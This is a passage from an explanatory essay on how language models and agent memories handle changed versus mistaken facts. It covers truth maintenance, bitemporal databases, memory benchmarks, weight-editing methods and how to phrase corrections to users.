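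After a change, the model keeps everything it believed about the time before July. It becomes less certain of beliefs about the present that assume things have stayed as they were. A new chief executive may replace the deputy, drop the Spanish plan or break off the talks, so these are less likely to have lasted than nine months alone would suggest. But the article doesn't mention them, so the model has no reason to abandon those beliefs. It can be more confident that a contract A signed in 2025 still holds than that the talks continue, because the contract binds the company whoever runs it.

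If B has been in charge since 2024, the plan and the talks from 2025 are as likely to continue as before, and the model only has to credit them to B. The model has a different reason to doubt that D is still the deputy. If it learned about D from the same old pages that named A, D may have left too.

### Conclusions that lose their support

If the historian was born in 1951, the model's old answer of 1948 was never right. If the model had concluded that the historian was older than a brother born in 1950, it must drop that conclusion. It may also have concluded that the historian had retired by 2015, on the grounds that the historian was 67 by then. The historian would in fact have been about 64, which makes retirement by 2015 less likely on age alone, but the conclusion still holds if the university announced the retirement in 2014.

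A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, stores the reasons for each conclusion. When a reason fails, the program withdraws the conclusion only if no other reason supports it.

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, can do the same with evidence in the conversation. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still right, but the models chose B only 46.7 percent of the time. When the candidate with priority did not have the highest score, the withdrawal changed the right answer, and the models got it right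 93.1 percent of the time.

| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because the models had answered every question correctly beforehand. Many seem to have treated the loss of B's priority as a reason against B. In some written explanations, the model left B out and compared only the other two candidates. The models varied widely. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91 percent of the time. The pattern was reversed on bAbI, where the models more often failed to change an answer than to keep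 one.

Brief written reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent. An instruction to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy across the four tasks by 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on a task raised this accuracy by 32 to 53 points on the same task, but fine-tuning on the candidate task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the other three. The models may therefore have learned the patterns of each task more than a general habit of checking whether the remaining reasons still support the answer.

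*AGM-Bench* found a related weakness in seven then-frontier models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In 2,400 artificial scenarios, the models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they changed more beliefs than they had to. After several successive revisions, they kept information that the user had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. The models trained to reason did better on a single revision but got worse faster over a series.

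In both studies, all the evidence was in the model's input. The historian's case is harder because the reasons for the old conclusions may be in the model's weights, where it cannot reread them.

### Two times for every entry

Databases can record both a change and a correction without losing anything. Each entry gets two periods, one for when the fact was true and one for when the database contained the entry. These are now usually called valid time, a term Richard Snodgrass used in 1984, and transaction time. The database language standard SQL:2011 supports both.

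Suppose a company database lists A as chief executive from January 2024, and a clerk reads the October article. The table shows what the database contains afterwards in two cases: B took over in July, or B had held the post since January 2024 and A never held it. A dash means the period has not ended.

| Case | Chief executive | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
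| Change | A | January 2024 | – | January 2024 | October 2026 |
| Change | A | January 2024 | July 2026 | October 2026 | – |
| Change | B | July 2026 | – | October 2026 | – |
| Correction | A | January 2024 | – | January 2024 | October 2026 |
| Correction | B | January 2024 | – | October 2026 | – |

A user can find out who ran the company in March 2025 by searching the rows that nobody has withdrawn. The result is A after the change and B after the correction. The user can also find out what the database would have returned in June 2026 by searching the rows that stood at that time, and the result is A in both cases. This second search can help explain why a colleague wrote to A that month.

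The clerk still has to decide which case it is. If the article doesn't say when B was appointed, the clerk has no date to enter under "true from", and a program that fills in today's date records a change without evidence for one.

### Memory for agents

An agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often has a memory outside the model's weights. Several recent designs, including Graphiti (described in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, 2026), store two timestamps with each fact. Engram, presented in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), also links each fact to the one it replaced. *Time and Space* (2026) mentions a system that records when somebody stated a fact, when the event happened, and when the fact was true. If a user writes on October 5 that B started "last Friday", the statement and the event have different dates.

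The second of the two times is of little use if the first is only a guess. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the program that uses the store supplies the valid time, typically the date of the conversation. B's term would then begin in October, not July. An update, like the correction above, ends only the period in which the old entry was on record. Unless the program also adds an entry for A that ends in July, no current entry covers March 2025. The old entry is still stored, but a search finds it only if withdrawn entries are included.

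Even one date per fact can help. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, the source of the earlier Wikipedia test, Özer and Yıldız also had the model extract facts from a page, each with a date, and answer from that list. The three models then lost 8 to 10 percent of the answers they had got right without a page, compared with 15 to 24 percent when they read whole pages. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary retrieval of short excerpts worked equally well.

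Dates don't show which other memories a change affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later writes that they have broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. The table gives its results by type of question and by whether the remark is about the same matter as the old memory or something else that affects it.

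| Type of question | Example | Same matter | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Practical | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| With a false assumption | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |

A model may identify a memory as out of date and still go along with a user who assumes it is current. This could happen when a user asks for a letter to "our chief executive, A" after A has left the post.

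In some scenarios, the expected answer goes further than the evidence supports. In one, a user who lived in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry hot spell, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. But the user might be on holiday, so a careful reader would treat the old address as uncertain.

When new information arrives in the memory system that Chao and colleagues built, a model decides whether each related memory should stay, become outdated, be replaced by a new value or count as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, the system raised the score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions containing a false assumption. On practical requests it scored 32 and 43 percent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

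Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to an agent's memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address is labelled "superseded". A memory that depended on it, such as an assumption about the commute, becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that memory becomes "historical only". The agent deletes nothing, so it can still answer questions about the Sydney years. In a test with 300 questions, the full system made 3 errors and a version that didn't label the affected memories and decisions made 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

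Wang and colleagues supplied the links between memories by hand, and finding those links is likely to be the hard part. Their program also has separate labels for memories that new evidence contradicts and for conclusions derived from them. It stops retrieving anything with either label. A correction needs similar treatment, but every case in their test is a change, so the results don't show whether the program can handle an error.

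### Edits to the weights

Changing a fact in the weights is harder, because an edit has no separate row in which to keep the old answer. Yin and colleagues, who found that edited models forgot the past, proposed a partial remedy named METO. It edits in the old fact, with its dates, alongside the new one, and trains the model to fill in the dates. With the editing method ROME, METO raised accuracy on dated questions about the old fact from 2.4 to 20.3 percent. With another method, MEMIT, it raised that accuracy from 2.2 to 30.3 percent, but accuracy on the new fact fell from 99.7 to 86.4 percent. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) gives an example of the same problem with a third method, WISE, in which the edited model repeats the latest value for every date.

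Huang and colleagues offer an explanation. Methods such as ROME change the weights that process the last token of the subject's name, in the early layers of the network. In LLaMA-3, the activations there were almost the same whether the question was about the old date or the new one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the inputs to the edited weights for the two dates and Δ*W* is the edit, the edit's effects on the two questions can differ by at most

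‖Δ*W*‖ × ‖*k*₁ − *k*₂‖.

When the inputs for two dates are nearly the same, an edit of moderate size can't write A for one date and B for the other. PRISM Edit therefore writes a single value that later layers can read as A or B, depending on the date.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Niwa and colleagues, in which copying the activation at the end of a person's name from a 2010 question into a 2020 question shifted the answer towards 2010. The two results are compatible if the small difference between the activations carries the date. Huang and colleagues' own evidence suggests that it does. When they blocked the flow of date information in layers 2 to 8 of an edited model, the share of facts for which the model got both the old and the new answer right fell from 74 to 23 percent.

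On real changes, PRISM Edit got both the old and new answers right for 37.4 percent of facts, compared with 19.4 percent for the next best method and 13.1 percent for METO. LLaMA-3 gave the correct old answer for only 15.7 percent of these facts before any edit and for 60.8 percent afterwards. So the method taught the model most of those correct old answers rather than just preserving them.

PRISM Edit requires the developer to specify which answer belongs to which date. When a fact has changed, the developer supplies A for 2025 and B for 2026. To correct an error, the developer would have to supply B for both years, because the part of the method that protects the old answer would otherwise preserve the mistake.

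### What would a rational edit do?

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that no one has specified what an edited model should believe. An edit usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or context. An edit such as "The chief executive is" and "B" also lacks these, and it doesn't show whether B is new to the job.

Even a clear statement can leave many possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many places they might live instead. The paper treats these cases as the same difficulty, but the first case calls for revision and the second for update.

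The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which evaluations had left out. Working out every consequence takes computing time that an agent may need for its task, so at some point it is rational to stop.

To get a clear standard, the paper's researchers trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world where some facts make others more likely. For example, somebody with a degree from a school of architecture is likely to be an architect. The researchers then edited the model and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edits changed the intended answer, but the probabilities of related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones. The Bayesian reasoner learns about a fixed world, so this is a standard for revision. A test of update would need a world where facts can change, such as an architect's job.

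The argument is strongest for beliefs such as those about the deputy and the Spanish shops, where informed people could disagree about how much confidence the model should lose. It is weaker for the first two rows of the table. If B took over in July 2026, a model that no longer names A for March 2025 is wrong by any reasonable standard.

### What to tell the user

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, told the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2025 would, and not to confirm or deny claims about later events. Google's prompting advice for Gemini 3 suggests stating the model's cutoff and the current year. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, covers uncertainty in general, and ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one and no answer above a wrong one.

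Anthropic's rule would have prevented denials like ChatGPT's about Maduro and Machado. It suits a claim that a user makes without evidence, but it is too cautious for an article from a reliable newspaper, which gives the model good reason to name B. The rule also covers only events after the cutoff, so it doesn't help when the model was already wrong.

Saying "I was wrong" requires evidence that the belief was false at the cutoff. An article that gives 2024 as the year B took charge provides that evidence, as does a reliable obituary with a different birth year. If the article names B without a start date, an apology for bad information may be false, because the belief may have been true at the cutoff.

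To say "This has changed since my training", a model needs a date for the change and a reliable training cutoff. A change in July 2026 comes after a January 2026 cutoff, so the wording fits if the developer supplied the cutoff. A model's own impression of its cutoff can be wrong by years. The article should also name A as the predecessor, because if it names C, the model was also wrong about A.

When the article gives no date, the model should say that it cannot tell whether its earlier belief was wrong from the start or became out of date, but it can still say which is more likely. Under the assumptions used earlier, and if the report is true, the probability that the chief executive changed after the cutoff is 24 percent after one month, 74 percent after nine months and 87 percent after two years. A model that always said the chief executive had changed since the cutoff would therefore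 be wrong about a quarter of the time after nine months. When the article does give a date, saying "I cannot tell" withholds information from the user.

A user who only wants to know who runs the company doesn't need an explanation. "B, according to the October article" is enough. The explanation matters when the user asks about the past, or when the model has already answered A in the same conversation. In the second case, "I was wrong" is partly true even if the leadership changed, because the model's answer was wrong in October although its belief about January was right. The model could say, "My earlier answer was out of date. The article reports that B took over from A in July."
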